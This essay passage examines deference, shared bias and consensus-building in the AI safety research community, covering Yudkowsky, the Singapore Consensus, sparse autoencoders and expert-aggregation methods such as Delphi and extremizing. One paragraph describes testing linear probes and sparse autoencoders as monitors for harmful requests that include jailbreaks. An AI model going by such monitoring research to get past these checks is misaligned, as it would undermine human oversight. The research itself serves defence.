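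The critic also offered some evidence that people defer to Yudkowsky. In 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die soon. It contained no substantial new argument but provoked a strong reaction. The critic thought a similar essay by anyone else would not have done so. The reaction shows that people care what Yudkowsky believes, though some of those who reacted were objecting. The critic later admitted that the failed predictions cited in the critical post were a biased sample, and that the post hadn't properly weighed them against the reasons for trusting Yudkowsky.

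Another researcher replied that anyone who says bold things about a new subject will end up with a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a large claim that could fail. In this researcher's view, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and Yudkowsky has been unusually good at finding those. The researcher also pointed out that judging people by their stated probabilities rewards those who quietly blend in everyone else's opinions. If readers then defer to these people, who are themselves deferring to others, the original thinkers lose influence.

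The two sides were partly talking about different things, since someone can be the best source of new ideas in a field without being the best source of probabilities. The critic answered that most of the community already takes AI risk seriously and now needs to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon is nearer 5% or 99%. I think this is right, so we should judge Yudkowsky's arguments separately from his numbers. The reply's other main evidence was that effective altruists had moved strongly towards his views over the previous decade. That would support him if arguments and events had persuaded them, but the critic's complaint was that many had moved out of deference.

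People in the field often contradict its leaders in public, which counts against the view that the field obeys them. The exchange about Yudkowsky took place on one of the community's forums. Around the same time, Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Some of McLean's interviewees criticized Yudkowsky by name and on the record as too confident of disaster. But most people who publicly contradict the leaders are senior, and McLean deliberately interviewed senior people. A student who sides with Christiano against Yudkowsky may simply be deferring to Christiano.

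### A one-sided search for arguments

A community can also end up with a shared bias even when nobody defers and everyone weighs the arguments fairly. A member of the Samotsvety forecasting team gives this as a reason for being uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk. The forecaster argues that a small, capable group has spent years looking for reasons to think AI will be catastrophic, and that no comparable group has put as much time into the opposite case because people who find the idea absurd usually work on something else.

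Suppose there are 50 good arguments on each side of a question. Believers who work on it full-time find 40 of theirs, while critics who think about it for an occasional weekend find five. Every fair-minded newcomer who reads everything will see 40 arguments for the believers' side and five for the critics', and will side with the believers. The team compares this to religious apologetics, where far more people work full-time on defending a faith than on refuting it.

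The imbalance also affects individual conversations. Each sceptic raises their own objection, and the community has heard it before and has an answer ready. The community may win every debate even if the sceptics' combined objections would outweigh its case. The forecaster also finds it suspicious that people who move to the Bay Area often come to believe the risk is higher, since isolating people from their usual surroundings makes many beliefs more persuasive, true or false. But people who move there also meet the engineers who build the most advanced systems, which could give them real evidence.

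The argument is a good reason to distrust one's sense of having won the debate, but the conclusion could still be right. The forecaster still put the chance of catastrophe at around 10%. Correct theories also go through a stage when only their supporters work on them, and biologists who defend evolution against creationists also have a ready answer to every objection.

Some arguments for expecting danger are missing too. An easy way to build a dangerous AI would be a strong reason to expect danger soon, but a responsible person who saw one wouldn't publish it. Cotra told McLean that researchers at places like MIRI had been too secretive about their results, partly because they feared helping AI developers. She also thought secret work tends to be poor, since few people with other perspectives have criticised it. Companies hold back findings for different reasons. A former OpenAI researcher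 told Transformer there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Nobody knows how these omissions compare in size with the shortage of dedicated sceptics.

The 2023 debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters partly tests the argument. The sceptics spent far longer on the arguments than most critics would, and their median estimate hardly moved, so the community's prepared answers don't persuade everyone who hears them. But those sceptics had formed their views before the debate began. The selection argument is mainly about who enters the field, and Field's results fit that well. If people who find the case unconvincing leave early, those who know its concepts will tend to be those who believe it.

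### Do mentors pass on judgment or opinions?

Newcomers might be most likely to pick up opinions, along with skills, in mentoring programmes. MATS has generally not accepted participants without a mentor, and it selects people partly for their ability to absorb a mentor's way of thinking. In a public discussion of its strategy, it said that if nobody learned from experienced researchers, the field would fill up with naive and overconfident newcomers who repeat old mistakes, and that if everybody deferred to their mentors, the field would get stuck with existing approaches. MATS says it guards against the second danger by having participants examine their assumptions and debate one another.

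A participant in that discussion worried more about too little deference. Newcomers who don't learn from experienced people often learn from equally inexperienced friends instead, and mentors who have heard that deference is bad may hesitate to teach. The worry is fair, because twenty beginners who work everything out for themselves may have unrelated but very large errors. If each beginner's estimate had a standard error of 30 years, the average of 20 independent estimates would have a standard error of about 6.7 years, so it would be less accurate than the estimate of one mentor with a standard error of six years.

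MATS describes its intentions, and we would need other evidence to know whether it achieves them. Debates between participants won't expose an assumption that all their mentors share. Comparing participants' forecasts before and after the programme with those of their mentors would be informative. If each participant's views moved towards those of their own mentor, even on topics the two had never worked on together, the programme would be passing on opinions as well as methods.

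### Who speaks up

Critics and defenders of the field both choose whether to speak, so their accounts may not be representative. Suppose one researcher in ten has felt pressure to agree with colleagues. If those researchers are five times as likely as others to talk about it, 36% of the accounts we hear will mention pressure. If they are half as likely to talk because they fear for their careers, the figure will be about 5%. The same field could therefore look oppressive or healthy. People who left in frustration also have more reason to complain than those who stayed, who have more reason to think the community works well.

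The complaints aren't independent of one another either. Krueger and Adam Gleave, who founded FAR AI, are among the critics in both McLean's interviews and Transformer's article, so treating these as separate investigations counts some witnesses twice. FAR AI also funded the interviews. Researchers have been reading about groupthink on their forums for years, and some who now call the field insular may have picked up that opinion there, so the eight such answers out of 17 are worth fewer than eight separate observations.

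People's accounts of their own deference are also unreliable, so a claim to think for oneself is weak evidence of doing so. Senior researchers tend to be pleased when others reach the same view independently, since it suggests good judgment, and this gives junior researchers a reason to present a borrowed view as their own. After a while, the junior researchers may sincerely forget where they got it.

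Admissions of deference are better evidence, because they don't make the speaker look good. Benson-Tilsen admitted to following Yudkowsky into decision theory, and the newcomer with the die nearly chose a career by rolling it. Such accounts show that deference has shaped real decisions in this field, but not how many people it has affected or whether those people would have been more accurate on their own. To measure how common it is, someone would have to ask a random sample of researchers, anonymously, where they got their view on a specific question and what they had believed before.

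## How the field settles on research priorities

Benson-Tilsen followed Yudkowsky into decision theory, and by his account the harm was that so many people made similar choices and neglected public persuasion. Decision theory may still have been well worth studying. A research priority has no single true value, so it can't be wrong in the way that a forecast can be off by ten years.

Independent mistakes do less harm in setting research priorities than in forecasting. Forecasters' errors cancel only when somebody averages the forecasts, whereas funders who judge independently are less likely to all overlook a good proposal, even if nobody combines their judgments. Suppose ten funders each have a 70% chance of overlooking a particular good proposal. All ten will overlook it about 3% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 70% of the time if they always judge alike.

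This protection also makes useless proposals more likely to get funded. If each of ten independent funders has a 10% chance of backing a given useless proposal, at least one will back it 65% of the time. The protection is often worth this extra waste, because a useless project usually wastes one grant, while neglecting a useful one may leave a serious danger unsolved. Kitcher's chemists likewise did better when they split up.

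### How joint documents are made

The field's most formal attempts to agree on priorities are joint documents. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to settle on an agenda for technical research, published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). A planning committee of eight, including Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing agendas, some of them by AI companies. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending. After several rounds of written and in-person comments, the final text presented what the group called "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

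The guests included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, officials from several governments' AI safety institutes, academics from China and the West, and the head of MIRI, one of the organisations most worried about AI. But Song and colleagues mention no round in which participants listed their own priorities before seeing the draft, and no procedure for recording dissent. Everyone therefore started from the same list, much as participants in some laboratory experiments saw the running consensus before they answered. People are good at improving the topics they are shown but may not think of ones the draft leaves out.

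*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the agenda by nearly the same process, with participants from 13 countries. Its 14-member steering committee included all eight members of the first committee. The new edition reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities". The participants had all commented on the same drafts, so we can't tell how much they agreed beforehand.

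The International AI Safety Report has a different purpose, which is to summarise evidence for governments without recommending policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a team of more than 30, chaired by Bengio, writes it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues report that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the panel. Here too, the published description of the process includes no separate first round of opinions. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content.

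According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor or any government. So although more than 100 experts contributed, we can't assume they all endorsed any particular finding. They didn't all think alike. The writers included Tom Davidson, who had updated Cotra's model, and Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of predictions that AI will soon transform the world.

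The same people often work on several of these documents. Two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the International AI Safety Report, and three members of the Singapore steering committee were senior advisers to that report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa. In July 2026, the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Five months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had described much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma". The warning may well be right, but the panel and the report are not independent sources for it.

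### Does seeking consensus hide the extremes?

Climate scientists had a similar argument two decades ago. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) criticised the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, for its emphasis on consensus. They argued that this focused policymakers on the expected outcomes, when they also needed to understand more extreme possibilities. Michael Oppenheimer had himself been a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*.

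Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints much of the article. Its main example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range excluded rapid changes in the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, which the models could not yet represent. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. Recent observations had shown how poor the ice-sheet models were, yet the top of the range was lower than in the previous assessment. The full chapters explained these limits, but the much more widely read summary often omitted the caveats or made them hard to understand.

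Oppenheimer and colleagues also described what amounts to a shared bias. Different climate models made similar assumptions about how warming soils release carbon, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Earlier projections of ozone loss had a similar problem. From 1974, scientists made these projections with models that covered reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out another class of reactions, which most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985.

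A letter to *Science* in January 2008 rejected the criticism of the sea-level projection as misleading, according to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). It is indeed hard to show that the search for consensus caused the omission, because a scientist working alone with the same models would have left out the same ice. But Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the IPCC could have used other methods, such as asking individual experts for their estimates.

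The joint documents on AI seem less likely than the IPCC's summary to leave out alarming possibilities. Government officials approve the IPCC's summary line by line, but governments have no veto over the International AI Safety Report. The report's summary says that AI progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". A process that removed every disputed extreme claim would probably have removed that warning.

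Adding a topic to a research agenda is also easier than widening a numerical range. Song and colleagues say they tried to include the topics researchers suggested, and the 2026 edition lists priorities in seven areas, from child safety to loss of control over AI. The greater danger may therefore be that the list gives too little indication of which topics matter most. If a group adds a topic whenever a few members ask for it, a topic that 90 of 100 people consider vital can look the same as one that only three consider vital. Such a list is little help to a funder who can afford five projects, and a researcher with an unpopular idea can't tell from it how few people support the idea.

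Both editions deliberately leave out AI policy research. That is a reasonable limit for a technical agenda, but it excludes the kind of work that Benson-Tilsen thinks the field neglected. If funders treated the agenda as a complete list of what AI safety needs, they would all overlook policy research.

The best defence of these documents is that they coordinate people, which a collection of separate opinions can't do. A ministry can't base a funding programme on 100 different lists. Companies also hesitate to share safety findings unless their competitors do the same, so a public list of subjects on which sharing does them little harm is useful. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information. Even the IPCC's critics credited its early reports with helping to bring about the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol.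 They thought consensus had become less important by 2007 because the basic science was well established.

Governments have been assessing AI together only since a summit in 2023, so common ground may still be more useful to them than it was to climate negotiators in 2007. But AI changes much faster than the climate. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began publishing updates between the annual editions for this reason. Oppenheimer and colleagues had wanted similar publications for climate science, with small groups, perhaps competing teams of experts, writing short reports on particular dangers.

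### The rush into sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also converge on a method without any joint document. A recent example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely means much to a person, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands or more. In the basic version, training minimises

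squared reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

The first term rewards the network for reproducing the activations accurately. The second penalises it for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people understand, such as cake or deception, so they could see which concepts a model was using.

Sparse autoencoders became popular quickly. In a 2024 progress update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they and much of the interpretability community had invested heavily in the method, although nobody had a list of a model's "true" features to check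 the results against. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious tasks later, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler methods couldn't.

The researchers tested ways to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. They trained classifiers on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. The simplest classifier was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and classifies the request as harmful if the sum is high enough. It was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't even fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further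 on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other studies had also found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at related tasks, and there were few convincing successes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that the method sometimes beat simpler ones on individual datasets, but adding it to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-authored that paper, so the two negative results are not fully independent.

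Some of the evidence suggests that this was herding. Kantamneni and Engels noticed that earlier papers had reported surprisingly few failures, and that each success concerned a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that they were repeatedly misled by promising results whose advantage disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win".

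Researchers' hopes for a method can produce a shared bias even if nobody copies anyone. Suppose 20 teams test a method that has no real advantage, and comparing it with a weak alternative gives each team a one-in-five chance of a promising result. If teams publish only promising results, readers will see about four successes and no failures. Even a newcomer who reads all of the papers carefully will get the wrong impression that the method has an advantage.

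There were also good reasons to try sparse autoencoders. They found far more structure in the activations than chance could explain, and the benefits would have been enormous if they had made models easy to understand. An approach with a 10% chance of transforming a field can deserve a lot of work, and its failure doesn't show that trying it was a mistake. The correction also came quickly, from people who had put work into the method themselves and published their data and reasoning. A field held together by social pressure would probably have taken longer to correct itself.

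On balance, the enthusiasm for the newer method looks like a sensible bet on shared evidence, but the field was slow to compare it with simple alternatives such as linear probes. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked, and thought developers could already use them to monitor AI systems cheaply. Linear probes were an old tool, and researchers might have tested them on this task sooner if they had been less excited about the newer method.

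The correction could itself start a cascade if researchers drop the method just because a prominent team did. Smith and colleagues tried to prevent this by presenting their claim that the field was "somewhat over invested" as speculation, and by saying that sparse autoencoders were still useful for exploring strange behaviour and finding flaws in datasets. The team had used them to find misleading formatting differences in its own data, though it thought simpler methods might have found these too.

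In 2026, researchers use sparse autoencoders as one tool among several, and few still expect them to make models transparent on their own. Google DeepMind released a new collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, and researchers have since studied whether the features that people find easiest to interpret are also the most useful for steering a model.

### How concentrated is the work?

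To check whether the field had put too much into one method, we would need to know each approach's share of its money or researchers. A simple measure of concentration is

effective number of approaches = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

The effective number of approaches is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. If five approaches each get 20%, the effective number is five. If one gets 60% and the other four get 10% each, it falls to 2.5. The same formula works for funders, but we can't calculate the concentration of funding from one donor's total, even one as large as Coefficient Giving's. High concentration also wouldn't prove that anyone had made a mistake, since the best approach should usually get the largest share.

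The number of funders matters less than how independently they choose. Ten foundations that all ask the same adviser will overlook the same proposals. A single foundation may back a wide range of work if its staff each control their own budget.

The Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, is a small example of how research topics cluster. Researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute wrote 93 proposals for two of its recent cohorts, all in three areas: keeping AI systems safe even if they work against their users, deliberately building misaligned models to study, and supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. A short fellowship has good reason to specialise, but if fellows keep working on the topics they start with, the proposals of these three institutions will influence what the field studies for years.

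### Do researchers agree about which proposals are good?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) started from those 93 proposals in *TASTE*, which studied whether AI models can tell which safety projects experienced researchers would prefer. They first had to find out how much the researchers agreed with each other. They had an AI model write 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each set of three, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

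To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. Someone who chose at random would agree with them half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, but this combines the effect of discussion with that of keeping only the most confident judgments. Over all the judgments, agreement with people outside the pair fell slightly, much as the groups in the Buenos Aires experiment moved further apart. Among the confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, so discussion may have helped researchers recognise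 which of their opinions were solid. But those figures rest on only 76 and 65 comparisons, and the rise could easily be chance.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would share that person's preference 77% of the time. A stricter method, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. These figures apply to unusually clear cases. They also measure agreement with one confident researcher rather than the value of the projects, which nobody carried out.

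We can still work out what the agreement implies about accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to an accuracy of p = 0.62, and 77% to p = 0.87. So researchers who hardly seem to agree could still be right considerably more often than chance. But if they share a bias, their accuracy will be lower than this.

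An AI model sorted 129 of the disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A partner can quickly clear up either problem. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about factual questions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. For instance, one researcher liked a project because it was a simple first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. Both kept their original rankings after talking it over.

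The low agreement counts against the idea that AI safety researchers all have the same taste. The ten participants came from only two places, the mentoring programme MATS and the research centre Constellation, where we might expect people to think especially alike. But they were choosing between detailed proposals that all grew out of the same three areas. Researchers could agree completely that those are the right areas and still disagree about individual projects, so the study tells us little about whether the field converges on broad directions.

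Haste may also explain some of the disagreement. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that each researcher spent about ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Funders and supervisors often have little time too, so whether a project goes ahead may depend a good deal on who happens to review it. That is unfair to applicants, but if several funders decide separately, a good proposal that one misjudges still has a chance with the others.

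Researchers could lose that second chance if they all let the same AI model decide. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 fell short partly because it overrated proposals that closely answered the question it had seen. If every funder used it to screen applications, they would all tend to reject the same unconventional projects.

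## Procedures that share reasons while keeping judgments separate

A group can share its reasons and still keep its members' judgments separate if everyone writes down an answer before the discussion and revises it in private afterwards. The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method. Researchers at the RAND Corporation designed it in the 1950s to get the benefits of an expert meeting without letting the loudest or most senior person decide the outcome.

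### The Delphi method

In the usual version of the Delphi method, each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A facilitator then sends everyone the group's median or mean, preferably with the reasons people gave but without their names. The experts revise their answers privately, often twice, and the facilitator averages the final answers. Anonymity reduces the influence of status and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. It doesn't correct errors that arise because everyone read the same misleading report.

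Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, tallied the studies that compared Delphi with the alternatives. Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in one. Compared with the plain average of judgments from people who had no contact, they were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. The tally favours Delphi, but many of the panels consisted of students, and a count of wins doesn't show how much accuracy improved.

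In one experiment, Rowe and Wright compared people who saw one another's reasons with people who saw only averages and people who saw nothing. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their estimates, but their accuracy improved the most. In some other studies, people who saw only averages did no better than people who simply answered again, and sometimes did worse. An expert who sees only an average can tell that others disagree, but not whether they know something the expert doesn't.

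Panelists' answers generally move closer together from round to round, even when they aren't becoming more accurate. In one study, naval personnel and staff of a computing company improved over the rounds on questions from their own fields but got worse on other questions. A facilitator should therefore stop when the answers settle, without pressing for agreement, and publish the first-round answers so that outsiders can see what the feedback changed.

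A variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion between two private estimates. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried it with 76 people, who forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. The median error of the eight groups fell by about 13%. People also gave ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, and the share of the groups' ranges that contained it rose from 69% to 77%. All the groups followed the same procedure, so some of the gain may have come from making a second estimate rather than from the discussion.

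Hemming and colleagues also found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and that the most accurate participants were not people their peers had recommended. AI safety researchers who choose whom to follow by reputation could likewise overlook the most accurate people.

Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) put IDEA questions to nine cybersecurity experts and reports that the process takes money and weeks or months of skilled people's time. A companion guide, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), says that the experts don't have to reach consensus or even change their first estimates.

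Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds they saw unsigned reasons and histograms of the answers. In the end, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. About 79% of the experts completed all three rounds.

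Anonymity couldn't remove what these experts already had in common. They had chosen to answer a survey about AI risk, and they rated severity only for risks in their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both could have made them more concerned than other experts. They also shared a scale that counted either a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths as catastrophic. If one expert pictures a financial crash and another a pandemic, averaging their probabilities doesn't give the probability of either event.

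### Teams that beat people working alone

The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, tested whether forecasters do better when they work independently or when they talk to one another. In a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, it randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25 (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). They forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

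The project measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, summed over the possible outcomes. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. In the first year, people who had received no training in probability had these average scores:

| How people worked | First week of a question | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.31 |
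| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Most of the teams' advantage appeared late, probably because members passed on news as it came in. But in the second year, teams were already ahead in the first week, scoring 0.38 against 0.46 for people working alone. Mellers and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists".

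That goes further than the evidence. The scores are for individuals and, as in the Zurich experiment, don't show whether the group's average improved. Team members were also coached in how to criticise one another constructively, so contact alone may not explain the whole gain. But *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examined group estimates of geopolitical events and found that discussion reduced independence only modestly, and that better group accuracy made up for the loss. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports that IDEA performed well compared with a simple average and a prediction market.

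Teams can still make larger errors than individuals when something unexpected happens. One question asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The team members had become confident together that no such confrontation would occur, though this one case doesn't outweigh the teams' better record over 199 questions.

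The trials are therefore evidence against isolating people, at least on questions that resolve within months and that members can find relevant news about. They don't show that a whole field should become one team. The project ran many teams, so it could still average across them, as the Buenos Aires experiment did with small separate groups.

### Reporting two numbers

People who have already talked can keep some of their judgments separate by each reporting two numbers, an independent impression and an *all-things-considered view*, which is what a person believes after giving other people's opinions whatever weight those opinions deserve. The all-things-considered view is usually the better guide to that person's own decisions, but anyone who wants to combine several people's judgments needs their independent impressions.

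Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe consider whether a safety method will work on larger models. They all start at even odds, and each runs a separate experiment. Ana's result favours "yes" by 4 to 1, while Ben's and Chloe's each favour "no" by 2 to 1. Ana reports first. Ben combines her result with his own, and Chloe combines all three.

| Person | Independent impression | All-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|
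| Ana | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 33% | 67% |
| Chloe | 33% | 50% |

A funder who sees only the right-hand column and treats the three views as separate evidence will multiply odds of 4 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, and get 8 to 1, or 89%. This counts Ana's result three times and Ben's twice. Multiplying the odds behind the independent impressions gives the correct answer, 4 × ½ × ½ = 1, or 50%. The usual practice of reporting one number led to the error, even though nobody in the example reasoned badly or hid anything.

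Reporting both numbers takes almost no effort, but it doesn't solve everything. If Ben and Chloe had analysed the same data, the funder would still count that data twice, so people should also list their main sources. And someone who has read a forum for ten years may be unable to say what they would think without it. It would help if newcomers recorded their impressions early, ideally before reading the field's best-known forecasts.

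### When to push an average away from 50%

Forecasters with separate evidence are collectively entitled to more confidence than any of them has alone. *Extremizing* corrects for this by pushing the average probability away from 50%. If p is the average, the extremized probability is

pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

This raises the odds to the power a. If a = 1, nothing changes. If a = 2.5, an average of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 97% (odds of 32 to 1).

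Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this often helps. First, random errors pull the mean towards the middle, because someone who should say 95% can err upwards by at most five points but downwards by far more. The median largely avoids this. Second, careful forecasters know that they are missing information, so they give less extreme probabilities, although the group as a whole may have what each of them lacks. This affects both the mean and the median. In the Good Judgment Project's first-year data, the best value of a for the mean forecast was 2.4 among people who rated themselves more expert on a question and 3.1 among the rest. For the median, it was 1.8 and 2.3.

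Whether extremizing is right depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which an outsider can't tell from their forecasts alone. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) give a simple example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. Someone picks one of two coins at random, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Two forecasters each see a flip of that coin come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw different flips, the combined evidence gives 4/5, which is what extremizing with a = 2 produces. If they saw the same flip, the chance is still 2/3, and extremizing makes the forecast worse.

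AI safety researchers who have read the same reports are like the forecasters who saw one flip. If ten of them say 80% on the strength of one experiment, extremizing with a = 2.5 puts the chance that they are wrong at 3% when the true chance is 20%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) says that the average forecast of people who work closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. Baron and colleagues add that if all the forecasters have all the available information, a should be 1. They have also seen data where the best value was below 1, presumably because people were already overconfident.

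For estimates of catastrophe, even the direction of the correction is uncertain. With a = 2.5, an average risk of 10% becomes 0.4%, but pushing away from 50% makes sense only if people started from 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says to push a forecast away from the *prior*, the probability people would give before seeing any evidence. If two researchers both started at 1%, and separate evidence brought each of them to 10%, then each one's evidence multiplied the odds by 11, and together they should be at 55%. The same two answers of 10% could justify 0.4%, 10% or 55%, depending on where people started and what evidence they share, so an organiser who knows neither should leave the average alone.

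### Correcting for shared evidence

An organiser can estimate how much evidence people share by asking one more question. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Asa Palley and Jack Soll have each person give an estimate and also predict the average of everyone else's estimates. The simplest version of their method, which they call *pivoting*, moves the group's average away from the average prediction by the distance between the two:

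corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

For example, a hundred researchers might all have read a report that points to 2040 for some AI milestone. Each also has private evidence, which on average points to 2060. If they consider the report and their private evidence equally reliable, their estimates will average 2050. Each knows that the others have read the report, and guesses that the others' private evidence agrees with his or her own estimate. Their predictions of the group's average will therefore average 2045, halfway between 2040 and 2050. The correction adds the 5-year difference between the average estimate and the average prediction to the average estimate, which gives 2055.

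If the private errors are independent, the best estimate is close to 2060, because a hundred pieces of private evidence should far outweigh one report. The plain average gives the report half the weight because everyone included it. Pivoting moves the estimate only part of the way to 2060, which is a sensible precaution when nobody knows exactly how people weighed their evidence.

The correction works only if people know what they share. If all the private evidence depends on an assumption that nobody has noticed, pivoting will leave that bias in place. Pivoting also uses people's guesses about others' forecasts as information, even when those guesses are bad. In the 2022 tournament, strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. If enough people make that mistake, pivoting will push the group's estimate down for no good reason. The tournament collected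 both participants' own forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts, so researchers could check whether pivoting would have improved the forecasts that have since resolved.

### Do AI forecasters and reviewers add independent judgments?

Language models could make structured panels much cheaper. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), for example, studies using them to produce the kind of structured risk estimates that expert panels make. However, a panel of ten models provides ten independent judgments only if the models make different mistakes.

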